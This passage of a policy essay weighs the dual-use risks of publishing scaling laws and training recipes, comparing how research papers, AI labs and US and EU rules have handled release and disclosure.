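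The survey's design also had weaknesses. Cotra chose the participants, some of whom might have wanted money from her employer, and the replies were not anonymous. She began her message by saying she wanted to launch the programme, which may have discouraged disagreement. She disclosed that she was married to Christiano, whose organisation could not apply for the money.

### Measurements and recipes

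Christiano's argument and the survey both concern measurements of what models can do, so neither settles whether researchers should publish training recipes. Christiano would also have shared small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from test results, but he did not make the same case for better ways to train the underlying models. One reader who found his essay helpful concluded that it is good to share test results but not techniques for training base models.

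Habryka made a similar distinction in his survey response. He thought paying for a $5 million run to train a leading model on many games would be bad, while fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million would probably do more good than harm. Most scaling studies would cost less than that, but they are often meant to make training more efficient, which is the effect he worried about.

A scaling study usually contains both kinds of information. The results released by Gadre and colleagues show how well models of different sizes answer test questions, which is close to what Christiano wanted people to share. Their list of 435 configurations shows how to train such models. A research group could publish the test results and withhold the configurations, but the work would then be much harder for outsiders to check. Porian and colleagues traced the dispute between OpenAI and DeepMind to details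 of the recipe, such as the warm-up and the batch size.

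## How authors of scaling studies have justified release

Gadre and colleagues explained why they released their models and results in one paragraph on broader impact in an appendix.

### Why Gadre and colleagues released their models

The researchers began with the known risks of language models, including toxic text and the automation of human work. They accepted that malicious people could misuse even research models, and that the models could harm well-meaning users. They then based the release on two considerations.

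One justification was the benefit to science. Gadre and colleagues hoped their release would let researchers who can't afford to train such models take part in scaling research. Porian and colleagues later reused the settings from Gadre and colleagues' study, and Kricheli and colleagues reused its runs.

Another justification for release was that better models were already public. Gadre and colleagues noted that models such as Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 outperformed theirs and were more likely to attract users. LLaMA-2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 15 times as much compute as training the largest models in their collection.

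They compared models by their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Of the 46 tests they list, four are in a "safety" category and cover social bias and private information. None was designed to measure how much a model would help an attacker. A direct test would probably have led to the same decision for base models this weak, but the choice of tests could matter a great deal for a stronger or more specialised model.

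The researchers also warned that these were base models, "intended as research artifacts only". The warning gives honest users a reason not to put one straight into a product, but it does nothing to stop malicious users. According to Kricheli and colleagues, the collection carries the MIT licence, which permits any use.

### The danger they named but did not weigh

Gadre and colleagues ended the paragraph with a warning that scaling laws could be misused. They did not estimate this danger, compare it with the benefits or explain why they published the laws anyway.

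The comparison with LLaMA concerns the 104 models, so it doesn't justify publishing the scaling law. A developer can use the law without downloading any of the models, and it is just as useful for planning a new model whether or not LLaMA-2 exists. Strong public models might make training a new one unnecessary, but the researchers did not make that argument.

They could have applied the same test to the law by asking what readers already had. The Hoffmann law had been public for two years, and the new loss law is a rewritten version of it. Over-training was also common. Besides LLaMA-2 7B, the paper lists existing models such as XGen 7B, trained on 210 tokens per parameter, and MPT 7B, trained on 140.

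The study added a law for average test error, a set of tested configurations, and evidence that the pattern holds up to 640 tokens per parameter. The error law is a poor guide to any single harmful skill. The configurations could save a company or a well-funded criminal group from having to search for its own, but it would still have to pay for the final training run. The study therefore probably added little danger, and the researchers could have argued this in a few sentences.

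Gadre and colleagues present scaling laws as a way to make expensive training runs less risky, and they name Chinchilla, PaLM and GPT-4 as models whose developers used them this way. Anyone who trains a model can get the same help, including people who would misuse it. Readers therefore need some reason to believe that the laws would be of little use to a misuser, such as a lack of chips or data, and the paper doesn't give one.

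### A firmer statement about smaller models

Kricheli and colleagues address misuse in a short passage on safeguards and in their answers to a conference checklist. They describe their checkpoints as "diagnostic data points, not deployable models" and note that their training text was already public and filtered. In one checklist answer they write that the models pose "no dual-use risk", and in another they call the misuse risk "negligible".

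The second wording is easier to defend because the researchers measured only loss and did not test for dangerous abilities. But the models are small enough to make the conclusion convincing even without such tests. The largest has 77 million parameters, and training the whole collection took about 3,600 chip-hours, excluding pilot and failed runs. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $7,200, so withholding the checkpoints would have stopped very few of the people able to use them.

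Their argument about the scaling law is less convincing. They call the risk of speeding up AI development marginal and indirect, and write that their warning about poorly designed studies "offsets" any acceleration from better scaling laws.

It is hard to see how the warning could offset the acceleration. A developer who heeds it will stop relying on a poorly determined fit and run a better-designed study, for which the paper provides a four-step recipe. The developer then wastes less compute, which is largely how the paper would accelerate development. The warning might make some people less confident in scaling laws and slower to invest, but the researchers don't argue this.

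They also write that scaling laws guide "multi-billion-dollar" training decisions. A small percentage improvement could save a leading developer tens of millions of dollars, even if it didn't help a criminal group.

### How much compute a better law could save

Kricheli and colleagues' two conflicting fits on Wikipedia text can be used to estimate what "marginal" means. They imply that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.36 or, with more varied runs, as C^0.68. If a developer knows the best size for one compute budget but uses the wrong exponent to plan a larger run, the planned size will be off by a factor of 10^(0.68−0.36) ≈ 2.1 after a tenfold increase in compute and 4.4 after a hundredfold increase.

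The corrected Hoffmann law, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, gives the cost of this mistake. At the best split of compute, the loss from limited model size is β/α times the loss from limited data. If a model is x times the best size, it reaches the same loss only when its number of training tokens is y times the best number, where:

(β/α) × x^(−α) + y^(−β) = β/α + 1

Training then takes x × y times as much compute as necessary.

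| Increase in compute | Error in model size | Compute needed if the model is too large | Compute needed if the model is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 times | 1.17 times the minimum | 1.31 times the minimum |
| 100 times | 4.4 times | 1.7 times the minimum | 6.4 times the minimum |

Over a tenfold increase, the better law saves at most about a quarter of the compute, which one could reasonably call marginal. Over a hundredfold increase it could save much more, especially for a developer who would otherwise train too small a model. A careful developer would notice such a large error in a medium-sized test run, but someone without the money or experience for test runs might not.

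These figures probably overstate the paper's effect, because there are doubts about the second fit and varied designs had no consistent advantage in larger models. "Marginal" may well be the right description, but the researchers' own results support it better than the claim about an offsetting warning does.

### What the conference asks authors to consider

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions. Kricheli and colleagues reproduce it with their answers and the organisers' guidelines.

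One question is whether a paper discusses possible negative effects on society. Authors should consider harm from a technology that works as intended, gives wrong results or is deliberately misused. They should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. The organisers give the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. Researchers who improve the quality of generative models may reasonably mention deepfakes, but those who develop "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

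The second example comes close to excusing scaling-law papers from discussing whether they help people build harmful models. A scaling law is about as general as an optimisation algorithm, and it mainly helps people get more from their compute. Under this guideline, Gadre and colleagues could have left out their sentence about malicious actors.

But a scaling law also resembles the first example. Hoffmann and colleagues used theirs to build a better generative model, Chinchilla. They expected a similar trade-off between model size and data for media other than text, and Kricheli and colleagues write that their analysis also applies to image generation. Someone training a deepfake model could therefore use this research quite directly.

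Another question is about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, and the organisers give pre-trained language models as an example. The small checkpoints from Kricheli and colleagues therefore call for explicit attention, while the method for planning much larger models is close to exempt. Gadre and colleagues made the same distinction when they weighed the release of their models but not of their scaling laws.

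Other parts of the checklist encourage disclosure. Authors report their training settings and the compute they used, and the organisers ask whether the full project took more compute than the reported experiments. They also warn that reviewers will take a poor view of experiments nobody can reproduce. But the conference won't normally reject a paper for lacking code, and it accepts that authors may limit access to a model, for example to registered users. Authors could therefore meet these requirements while withholding the larger checkpoints from a scaling study.

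### Should general methods be exempt?

The exemption has a practical justification. Faster chips, better compilers and better training algorithms could all help someone build a harmful model. If every author had to mention this, reviewers would read nearly the same sentence in thousands of papers and learn nothing from it. Researchers who develop a general method also rarely know who might misuse it or how. The exemption lets reviewers focus on papers more directly connected to harm, such as the data-poisoning study.

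The statements in both scaling studies partly support this argument. Gadre and colleagues mentioned the danger and Kricheli and colleagues called it marginal, but neither group gave readers a way to judge how large it is. Requiring authors to mention misuse could easily lead to more statements like these.

But a general method can have a large effect because it helps with every application, including harmful ones. A method that halves the cost of training, as the Hoffmann rule could have done for Gopher, deserves more attention than one that saves 2%, even if both are equally general. The exemption also makes it easy to overlook how small improvements add up, since each research team can correctly treat its own contribution as too general to discuss.

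Authors also know more than the exemption implies. They may be unable to predict who will misuse a method, but they can usually estimate how much compute it saves. They often give this estimate when describing the method's benefits, so considering who else could use the savings would take little extra work.

The organisers overlook this problem when they suggest ways to reduce harm. Alongside restricted access and monitoring for misuse, they list "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" (machine learning). This could reduce some harms, such as the concentration of AI in a few wealthy companies. But a scaling law is potentially useful to a malicious developer precisely because it makes training cheaper and easier.

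A narrower exemption would keep most of the advantages. Researchers who publish general methods would not have to speculate about particular crimes. If their method saved substantial compute, they would report the compute-equivalent gain at several budgets, such as 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and state what readers could already do with earlier methods. Reviewers could check these numbers, which they can't do with a general statement about malicious actors. Someone would still have to decide what counts as substantial, and a twofold threshold, for example, would miss many small improvements.

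### What the two best-known scaling papers said about misuse

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which started the modern literature, does not discuss misuse. Its listed caveats are all technical, such as the lack of a theory to explain the laws. Kaplan and colleagues came closest to a safety concern when they noted that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They presented this as a question for further research and concluded that larger models would keep getting better.

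Authors who didn't mention the danger may still have considered it. Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, among others, for comments on drafts, but the paper doesn't indicate whether misuse came up.

Hoffmann and colleagues addressed misuse of their model, Chinchilla, but did not discuss misuse of their scaling law. They kept the model within DeepMind and listed harmful uses, including deliberate misinformation and racist or sexist text. They referred readers to earlier work on the risks of language models for a fuller discussion. They also considered removing toxic content from the training data, but decided against it because filtering can introduce new biases.

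"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models," the paper that introduced Chinchilla, traces one harm to its scaling law. Following the law means training on much more text, which encourages developers to collect larger datasets containing more private information and toxic language. To test whether better training made a model more toxic, the paper compared 25,000 passages generated by Chinchilla with passages from Gopher. The average toxicity scores were almost the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. The models wrote these passages without a prompt, so the test does not show what a malicious user could get from them.

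Other results in the paper are more relevant to misuse, although the researchers did not make that connection. Chinchilla scored 76.0% on multiple-choice questions about computer security, compared with 65.0% for Gopher, and 53.6% on virology, compared with 47.0%. Its average across all 57 subjects was 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher's, so the gains in these two subjects were roughly typical. Exam questions don't measure the ability to carry out an attack, and Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimiser and some other details. But the results illustrate how better use of compute can raise performance in sensitive subjects without anyone aiming for it.

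Hoffmann and colleagues also praised the smaller model as easier to run on modest hardware, which would also help someone misusing it. They published the law, the recommended sizes for other budgets and the architectures of 50 models, and described their methods as "easy to reproduce in new settings". Keeping Chinchilla private did not stop others from building something similar. Gadre and colleagues list a LLaMA model with about as many parameters as Chinchilla and the same 1.4 trillion training tokens, and describe LLaMA as publicly available. This doesn't prove that Meta followed the Hoffmann law, but withholding one model offers limited protection when other developers know what size to build.

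| Study | What the researchers did about misuse of models | What they wrote about misuse of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | No discussion | Nothing |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Kept Chinchilla private and listed harmful uses | Nothing |
| Gadre and colleagues | Released the models after comparing them with stronger public ones | Named the danger without weighing it |
| Kricheli and colleagues | Released very small models and called the risk negligible | Called the acceleration marginal, without an estimate |

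These four papers are a small, hand-picked sample, so they can't show how common such statements are. The two that mention misuse of the scaling law are the most recent, but they also come mainly from university researchers, while the earlier two come from OpenAI and DeepMind. The difference could reflect changing expectations, different employers or the choice of papers.

None of the four research groups estimated how much compute their scaling law would save someone building a harmful model, although Kaplan and colleagues derived a formula that could have helped. The formula gives the extra compute needed to train a model that is larger or smaller than the best size. They estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute, so a rough law would already give a misuser most of the benefit of a precise one.

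## How laboratories and governments have drawn the line

Few researchers explain why they publish a scaling law, but the companies that employ many of them have had to decide what to release, and governments have had to decide which releases to regulate. Most of these decisions concern trained models, and only a few concern the methods for making them.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger versions, the training text and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence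 of misuse by then.

In August, two researchers from Brown University trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By withholding its model, OpenAI had therefore delayed people with that much money and skill by about six months.

OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model, which an unskilled misuser could have run immediately, but published evidence that a well-funded developer could act on. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" compared four sizes of model, showed that performance improved steadily with size, and noted that even the largest had not learned everything it could from its training text. A company with enough chips could conclude that a bigger model would do better, a year before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws.

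### What the GPT-4 report left out

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

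The report did include a scaling curve. OpenAI had trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this law:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss and b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to accurately predict the model's final loss on a private collection of code. The company also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute.

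OpenAI did not print the values of a, b and c, and it scaled the chart so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. If G is GPT-4's actual training compute and x = C/G, the law becomes:

L = (a × G^b) × x^b + c

A reader could estimate b and c by measuring the points on the chart, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with DeepMind's. But this gives only the product a × G^b, not a itself, so the reader still can't calculate what loss to expect from 10^22 FLOP. The curve is evidence that OpenAI could predict performance across a 10,000-fold gap in compute, but it doesn't show how to split compute between model size and data.

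The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) showed that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. This told rival developers little, because they already knew that language models improve predictably. It was more useful to people interested in regulation, and OpenAI argued in the report that predicting a model's abilities in advance is important for safety. But the report left out the training compute, so outsiders could only estimate whether GPT-4 would exceed a legal compute threshold. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in 2025, it still withheld the training data and training code.

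### Anthropic's policy on capabilities research

Anthropic has the clearest stated policy against publishing this kind of work. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says it "generally" doesn't publish capabilities research, because it wants to avoid speeding up AI progress. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. It includes anything that makes language models more efficient, so the policy would cover most improvements to scaling laws.

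Several of Anthropic's founders worked on the 2019 research behind OpenAI's scaling laws, which they say partly justified the decision to train GPT-3. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic uses the same laws to argue that governments and civil society should prepare for rapid progress. It therefore benefits from the laws being public, but its policy is to keep most later improvements private.

It isn't always clear what counts as safety research. Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, qualified, since it also made models more commercially valuable. A study of how a danger changes with scale is easier to classify. Anthropic helped publish the data-poisoning experiments, whose main result was a scaling relationship, because developers needed to know about the weakness.

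The 2023 statement remains the fullest public account of the policy. In 2026 Anthropic also limited how much its model could help other developers. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the documentation for Claude Fable 5, released that June. Anthropic had made the model less effective at work on developing leading language models, such as building the systems that run the main stage of training. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of use, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

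Anthropic planned to hide these limits from users, which caused an outcry among researchers. It apologised and made the limits visible but kept them, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. He would have preferred Anthropic to drop them.

The episode shows why withholding papers may become less effective. A developer who can't read about a company's training methods could ask the company's model for advice instead. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was the best at finding scaling laws from other people's training records. A company that wants to slow the spread of training knowledge may therefore have to restrict both its publications and its models.

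### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

DeepMind published the Hoffmann study in 2022 with its formula and recommended model sizes. Three years later, the Financial Times reported that the company, by then part of Google DeepMind, had made it much harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's lead.

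DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper under these conditions. That example matters because OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's published design, as Márquez explains in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

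A new result as useful as the Hoffmann rule would probably count as strategic. Six months is also Cottier's best guess for how long another developer would have needed to discover the lessons of GPT-3 without OpenAI's paper. A six-month embargo could protect a commercial lead until competitors were likely to find the result themselves. It would do less to prevent misuse, because it would end whether or not anyone had prepared a defence.

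Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers in many industries would lose access to valuable work. She doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules.

Google has not announced whether the embargo still applies in late 2026, but other changes suggest that commercial pressure has grown. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The restructuring followed delays to a major model and the loss of several senior researchers. *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出* ("Nobel laureate gives way, co-founder Brin returns"), a Chinese news report by 鲍, describes a shift from research towards commercial products. It adds that the free release of AlphaFold had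 caused friction inside Google because it brought in little money, although a person close to the company disputed that there were tensions.

Google also has restrictions unrelated to papers. In September, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described protests at DeepMind against contract terms that forbid staff to criticise the company. These terms restrict what employees can say about possible harms, so they could hide problems even if the company published its research freely.

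### Organisations that publish their methods

Other developers continued to publish detailed training methods. In October 2025 researchers from Meta and several universities released *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Developers had lacked a reliable way to predict how much they would gain from more reinforcement learning. The researchers used more than 400,000 chip-hours and proposed this law:

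R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is its score before reinforcement learning, and A is the highest score the method can reach. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible improvement, and B controls how steeply performance rises. If B is 1, a model trained with three times M makes 75% of the possible improvement.

The researchers used the law to predict the later part of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its first half, and they published the full training recipe. One simple change, calculating the model's last layer at higher precision, raised A, the highest score the law allows, from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted law, a developer without this change could never reach a score of 0.55 with any amount of compute. No compute-equivalent gain can express this difference, so measuring a published recipe by the compute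 it saves can understate its value.

The study would have cost $800,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and it used newer chips that cost more than that. A criminal group could hardly have afforded to discover the recipe, but it could follow parts of the recipe on a smaller model. The change to the last layer came from a technical report by MiniMax, so an American company benefited from the openness of one of the Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distillation.

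Meta was becoming more cautious about releasing models at the same time. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. A year earlier he had argued that releasing models did not hurt Meta's revenue because the company did not depend on selling access to them. A company can therefore also have commercial reasons for openness, and these can change when it decides to sell access to its models.

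Chinese developers have published several influential scaling studies. DeepSeek released its own scaling laws in early 2024 and found that the best split between model size and data depends on data quality. The hyperparameter study by Li and colleagues came from StepFun. They trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million chip-hours, and published a rule for choosing learning rates and batch sizes so that others could avoid most of that computation.

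Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, closed in September 2025 but continued to release smaller ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, so Chinese developers had not generally stopped releasing weights. But none of the sixteen major open releases Mozilla examined came with a complete data recipe. Open releases usually lacked the full training data from the start, so its absence doesn't mean developers have recently become less open.

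The Allen Institute for AI goes furthest, releasing the data, code, records and intermediate checkpoints behind its models. As a non-profit, it has no commercial model to protect. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million to build open models for science, so the US government is helping to pay for publishing complete training recipes.

| Decision | What the developer released | What it withheld | Main stated reason |
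|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Paper and smallest model, then larger ones | Full model for nine months, training data and code | Misuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Paid access and a scaling curve without constants | Weights, size, compute, data and method | Competition and safety |
| Anthropic's research policy (2023) | Much of its safety research | Most capabilities research | Avoiding faster AI progress |
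| Google DeepMind's paper policy (2025) | Approved papers | "Strategic" papers for six months | Competition, according to staff |
| Meta's reinforcement-learning study (2025) | Scaling law and training recipe | Nothing essential to the method | Scientific progress |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 (2025) | Weights, data, code, records and checkpoints | Little | Open research |

### Can safety and commercial motives be told apart?

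A laboratory that keeps a more efficient training method secret protects its lead and also denies the method to malicious actors, so the decision alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

Choices that cost a company money provide better evidence. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google gave up potential sales when it restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon. Withholding a scaling law rarely requires such a sacrifice, because the company can still use the law internally and gains nothing directly from publishing it.

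Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research in which Google's models performed worse than others. Safety is unlikely to be the reason. DeepMind also reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, but the motive there is less clear because publishing a weakness could help attackers.

Outside evaluators offer a partial solution, because they can examine confidential information and report only what the public needs to know. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.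 Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and only removed confidential details. Evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

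Another person told Reuters that information the companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risks. Scaling results are a likely example. An evaluator may need to see a company's latest scaling curve to predict how capable its next model will be, and a competitor could use the same curve to plan its own training.

Two days after Reuters published its report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company can't make all of its safety information public because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". In 2023 Anthropic said it withheld work on efficiency to avoid speeding up AI progress. The two explanations are compatible, but in the newer one Anthropic openly treats training information as a commercial matter.

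Anthropic also gave METR access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This arrangement lets a company protect its trade secrets while an independent reviewer checks that the missing details don't hide a serious risk.

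California's SB 53 puts a similar idea into law. A large developer may remove information from its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Regulators can examine the reasons later, but the public still has to trust the developer's description.

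A company's motive for withholding scaling-law results matters less than who can see them. Sharing them confidentially with evaluators and regulators lets these outsiders check the company's safety claims without making training cheaper for everyone. If the company shares them with nobody, its secrecy limits public scrutiny as much as it limits misuse.

### The US government's advice on open weights

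In 2023 President Biden asked the US Commerce Department to advise on the risks and benefits of open weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments in a public consultation and reported in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concludes that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

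NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against agreed indicators and act if the danger increased, which could include restricting access to some models. One indicator was how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. Raschka and AISI have since measured this lag.

Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk compared with closed models, other technologies and less capable models. It also recognised that waiting for evidence has a weakness, because proof that a model is dangerous might arrive only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

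NTIA's advice covered models that pose serious security risks and have at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA counted intermediate checkpoints as model weights, but the largest models from Gadre and colleagues have only 6.9 billion parameters, too few to meet the definition. A size limit becomes less reliable when developers over-train, because a smaller model can then match a larger one. A limit based on training compute would avoid this problem.

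NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and the policy soon changed. President Trump revoked the order that prompted the report in January 2025. His administration's *AI Action Plan*, published that July, encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release weights. The plan also called for the government to evaluate leading models for national-security risks, so some of the monitoring NTIA wanted could continue without any presumption that weights might need restrictions.

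### Published research under US export controls

The US Commerce Department's export regulations cover certain goods, software and technology, including the technical knowledge needed to make a product. They exclude unclassified software and technology that someone has published, meaning that anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Posting a paper or code on a public website counts as publishing it. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript to a journal or conference abroad if they intend to make it public once it is accepted.

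A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists normally share widely. It applies only if the researchers have not agreed to keep the results secret for commercial or national-security reasons. Under a 1985 US policy, the government should normally classify research if national security requires control of the results.

These rules can treat a private transfer more strictly than worldwide publication. A company might need a licence to send confidential training code to one foreign business, depending on the code and the recipient. If the company posted the same code for everyone, the published-information exclusion would normally apply. The exclusion makes sense in rules meant to keep secrets from particular countries, since information that is already public can't be kept secret, but it doesn't prevent misuse that publication makes possible.

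The exclusion has exceptions. The government keeps some control over certain published encryption software and over files for 3D-printing guns. Officials can therefore restrict published material if they identify a specific danger, but no exception covers scaling laws.

Any new exception would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. The decision did not forbid all regulation of code, but the government would probably find it harder to justify restricting a formula in a scientific paper than restricting code, because a formula doesn't run on a computer and is only indirectly connected to harm.

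### The short-lived rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended export controls to model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. That is about 17,500 times the compute that the largest models from Gadre and colleagues required.

The rule exempted open weights because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time, and it noted that no open model had yet reached the threshold. The rule also applied a form of the marginal-risk test by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little if a better model was freely available.

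In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected to the burden on American companies and the effect on relations with other countries. The rule had never covered scaling papers, so its withdrawal did not affect them.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers who offer a general-purpose model in the EU to prepare technical documentation, including the number of parameters, the training method and the compute used. OpenAI left much of this information out of the GPT-4 report. Regulators can request the documentation, but developers don't have to publish it.

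Developers of open models are exempt from this duty if they use a free and open licence and publish the weights together with information about the model's design and use. They must still follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, models whose licences allow only research or exclude some users do not qualify for the exemption.

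The exemption requires openness about the model but not about how the developer trained it. A company that releases weights but keeps its training method and failed runs secret can qualify, just as the Allen Institute can. Developers therefore get no extra benefit under the Act for publishing the records most useful for checking scaling research.

Models lose the EU AI Act's exemption for open models if they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Protecting against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights, though it may still matter before release.

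Most scaling studies use far less compute than these limits. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The largest models that Gadre and colleagues trained needed about 6% of that. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is above the general-purpose threshold but well below the one for systemic risk. The Act also excludes models that developers make and use solely for scientific research, although developers could find it harder to rely on this exclusion if their licence allows any use.

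The Act does little about people who modify an open model for a harmful purpose. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. A criminal would be unlikely to comply anyway, so other laws would have to deal with the misuse.

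### What Congress is considering

No US or EU rule on AI restricts the publication of a scaling law. Export regulations exclude published research, and the EU AI Act regulates models and systems. California's SB 53 places duties on developers of the largest models but does not stop them from explaining how performance changes with compute.

The main US bills under discussion in late 2026 follow the same pattern of regulating models rather than papers. The AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None of the measures the article describes would require approval for a scientific paper.

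The draft SAFE AI Act could give the government more access to unpublished scaling results without changing what researchers may publish. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to predict how capable a planned model will be, and a company's private scaling laws would be an obvious source of evidence.
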